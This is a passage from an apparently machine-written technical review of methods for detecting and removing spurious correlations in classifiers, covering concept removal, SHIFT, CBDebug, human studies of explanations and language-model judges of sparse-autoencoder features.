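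The effect of removing a direction may also be temporary. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) analyses a simplified model that continues training after an intervention has removed a spurious feature. At first the model quickly recovers its performance by relying more on the core features and partly rebuilding the spurious one. It then slowly shifts back towards the spurious feature, and if training continues to convergence, it relies on that feature as much as before. Stopping between the two phases preserves most of the benefit, with slightly higher loss. But loss on the biased data keeps improving after that point, so it can't be used to decide when to stop.

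### Finding the bias from gradients

*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, May 2026) presents a method that looks for spurious concepts without a person or bias labels, and corrects the classifier without retraining it. Like Just Train Twice, the method assumes that a biased classifier's mistakes come mostly from the spurious feature. For example, a landbird that the classifier calls a waterbird probably has water in the background, and a waterbird that it misses probably doesn't.

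The method needs a held-out set with ordinary class labels, which the researchers call the audit set. It has four steps:

1. Cut the images that the classifier assigns to one class into patches, and collect their activations in a matrix A. Approximate A by UWᵀ, where no entry of U or W is negative. The columns of W are the concepts, and U records how active each one is in each patch.
2. For each misclassified image, change the activations a to a′ = a − d∇ₐL, where L is the loss for the correct label and d is the step size. The network's weights stay the same.
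3. Compare the active concepts before and after this change. A concept gets a high score if the change tends to switch it on in images of the class that the classifier missed, and off in images that it wrongly assigned to the class.
4. When the classifier is in use, subtract every concept with a score above 0.55 from its activations.

The score is the average of two net shares. Suppose the change switches a "sea" concept on in 70% of the missed waterbirds and off in 60% of the landbirds mistaken for waterbirds, and never does the reverse. The score is then 0.65, so the method removes the concept.

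| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 45.9% | 43.4% |
| Suspected bias concepts removed | 63.8% | 53.8% |
| Same number of random concepts removed | 43.7% | 45.4% |

Removing random concepts had little effect on average, so the method finds concepts that matter. But the results are far below those of deep feature reweighting (DFR), which uses group labels and reached 92.9% and 88.3%. The original Waterbirds classifier, a smaller network than usual, was also unusually weak. Even after correction, its worst-group accuracy was below the 72.6% that Liu and colleagues got from standard training.

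The method is not fully independent of bias labels, because Vitry and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.55 after checking on Waterbirds that concepts above it mostly showed background. They used the same settings on CelebA, so CelebA is the fairer test, and the gain there was smaller.

On Colored MNIST, the correction didn't help consistently. With an audit set in which colour and digit were unrelated, worst-group accuracy fell from 31.2% to 15.0%. Vitry and colleagues suggest that the concepts mixed colour with shape, so removing them also removed useful information. The method also needs mistakes to analyse, and an accurate classifier may not make enough of them.

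### Would a person notice an unexpected bias?

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some of the classifiers relied on an artificial signal added to the images. The researchers warned only one group of participants about possible spurious signals.

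Participants saw either no explanation or one of three kinds: a map of the important pixels, a score for the influence of named concepts, or a list of the most influential training images. The table shows the median ratings for the biased classifiers.

| Explanation | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Important pixels | 3 | 3 |
| Named concepts | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |

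The explanations made people more cautious, but without a warning, no group clearly rejected the biased classifiers. With a warning, only people who saw the concept scores clearly rejected them. In separate tests on hand X-rays, pixel maps often highlighted a hospital tag even when the classifier ignored it, so these maps can also cause false alarms.

SHIFT has an advantage over these older explanation methods: it gives the person a list of features to judge, so they don't have to guess which images or concepts to examine. But it works only if the autoencoder has captured the bias and the person recognises it as one. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still describes detecting spurious correlations as a significant challenge for interpretability methods. It notes that sparse autoencoders have shown promise when the spurious feature is simple, but often fail on data unlike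 the training data.

### Can the bias be removed on its own?

Information about one attribute can be spread over many directions. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) removed directions from models that combine images and text, then trained classifiers to recover the attribute from what was left. Removing one direction barely reduced the classifiers' accuracy. Removing five made the attribute much harder to recover and usually changed accuracy on other attributes by less than 1%. Removing ten noticeably reduced accuracy on the other attributes too.

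Sparse autoencoders may reduce such side effects. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) tried to stop a language model from learning particular formatting habits during training. Many interventions aimed at one habit also changed others, but two that used sparse autoencoders were more precise.

A bias can be hard to separate from the core feature. In CelebA, one concept that Vitry and colleagues' method flagged as a bias for the label "blond" consisted of patches of long blond hair. These patches contain both hair length, which is a clue to gender, and hair colour, which is the core feature. A person reviewing this concept would have no good option, because keeping it would preserve the gender clue and removing it would discard information about hair colour.

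Retraining can repair some of the damage. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) studies classifiers that first score an image for a list of concepts and then predict the label from those scores. A person can delete a concept such as "beach" from the list, but the remaining concepts may still carry some of the same information, and the classifier may have given too little weight to useful concepts while it relied on the deleted one.

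Their method, CBDebug, therefore uses the scores for the deleted concepts as substitutes for group labels. It trains a second classifier to tell real pairs of labels and concept scores from pairs with shuffled labels. It then uses this classifier's output to calculate a weight for each example, with the same density-ratio calculation that Choi and colleagues used for image generators, but with the shuffled data in place of a reference set. If the concept scores identified every background in Waterbirds perfectly, the ideal weights would be about 14.7 for a waterbird on land and 0.27 for a waterbird on water. CBDebug also pastes pieces of the unwanted concepts into some of the over-represented images. The complete method improved worst-group accuracy by up to 26%.

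*Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) also found retraining important. On Waterbirds, retraining with only bird-related concepts improved performance on the worst groups by 6 to 13 points. Deleting the other concepts without retraining left the classifiers badly calibrated, meaning their confidence no longer matched how often they were right.

### How can anyone tell whether it worked?

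Marks and colleagues corrected their classifier without balanced data, but they needed balanced data to measure the improvement. We calculate from their results that the original classifier was about 99% accurate on male professors and female nurses, the only groups in the training data. SHIFT without retraining lowered this to about 92%, but raised accuracy on female professors and male nurses from about 25% to 85%. Anyone who compared the two versions only on data like the training set would therefore have kept the biased one.

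Using the balanced set to choose the features would undo SHIFT's main advantage. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) trained a more specialised autoencoder and raised SHIFT's worst-group accuracy, measured before retraining, from 76.0% to 88.5%. But it replaced the person's judgement with a search for the features that contributed most to predicting gender on the balanced set. The result shows that better features can help, but not that a person would have picked the right ones.

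Test data can also show that a classifier has no bias to correct, and correcting it anyway can lower its accuracy. When Vitry and colleagues applied their method to classifiers trained on unbiased Colored MNIST, worst-group accuracy fell from 88.3% to 82.4% with one audit set and to 75.5% with another.

### Can a language model do the person's part?

Reading dozens of features takes time, and larger models have far more of them. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) therefore replaced the person in SHIFT with the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each feature, the model received five passages that activated it and five words that it promoted, and rated how closely the feature was related to concepts such as gender.

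The researchers improved the instructions using 60 features they had labelled by hand. Claude's agreement with their labels then reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Claude often missed a connection, so they counted a feature as related even if it received only the weakest rating.

*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, selects features with a classifier trained to recognise the spurious attribute, which avoids the cost and possible biases of such a judge. This works for comparing autoencoders, but it requires the bias labels that SHIFT was meant to make unnecessary.

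Later studies give better evidence on whether language models can tell that a feature has a clear meaning. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), people and language models had to spot a text that didn't belong with others that activate the same feature. Across 56 features, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy correlated with a person's at 0.84. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a language model explained features of an image model better than human users did, although the comparison covered only two features. Neither test required judging whether a classifier should use the feature.

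Choosing the right features is harder. In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026), three psychologists and the language model Qwen3-235B judged the same 723 candidate features. The psychologists accepted 138. The model accepted 103 of those, but also 183 that the psychologists had rejected, which made up nearly two-thirds of its choices. If SHIFT relied on choices with that error rate, it could switch off many useful features. In the study's final procedure, a psychologist checked the model's labels.

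**Testing the classifier from outside.** A language model can also look for a bias without reading internal features. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that proposes an explanation of what an image model relies on, then creates or edits pictures to test it. If the results don't fit, the agent revises the explanation and tests again. The researchers evaluated it on 130 models with built-in biases, such as a bird detector that responds more strongly to birds on a beach.

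The agent explained the models' behaviour better than earlier automated methods, but it was less accurate on biases that contradict common associations, such as a detector that responds more strongly to aprons on men. It also tended to stop after finding one cause. It found both attributes in 80% of cases when a model needed the two together, but in only 20% when either was enough. These percentages come from only five models of each kind.

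The agent found that a widely used object detector was better at detecting pedestrians near a crosswalk. Li and colleagues let users decide whether such a dependency is harmful. It clearly could be for a self-driving car, since people also cross the road elsewhere.

*UNMASK* corrects text classifiers with its language model's rules for detecting suspicious patterns. It uses statistical tests to select the rules that predict a label, then rewrites texts to remove the patterns those rules detect. If removing a pattern changes the classifier's predictions in the expected direction, the classifier depends on that pattern, and the rule can supply group labels for DFR.

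On CivilComments, this gave a worst-group accuracy of 71.8%, compared with the 70.1% that Kirichenko and colleagues got using DFR with human group labels. The rules covered six of the eight identities in the dataset but missed "male" and "female". They also can't express biases such as topic or style, which a simple test on the text can't detect.

The check on rewritten texts filters out some legitimate evidence, but not all of it. On two sets of reviews, the statistical tests picked out words that express an opinion, but rewriting the reviews without them barely changed the classifier's predictions, so they failed the check. On CivilComments, one of the ten patterns that passed was derogatory language. The check showed that the classifier used it, but a moderator looking for toxic comments would probably want it to.
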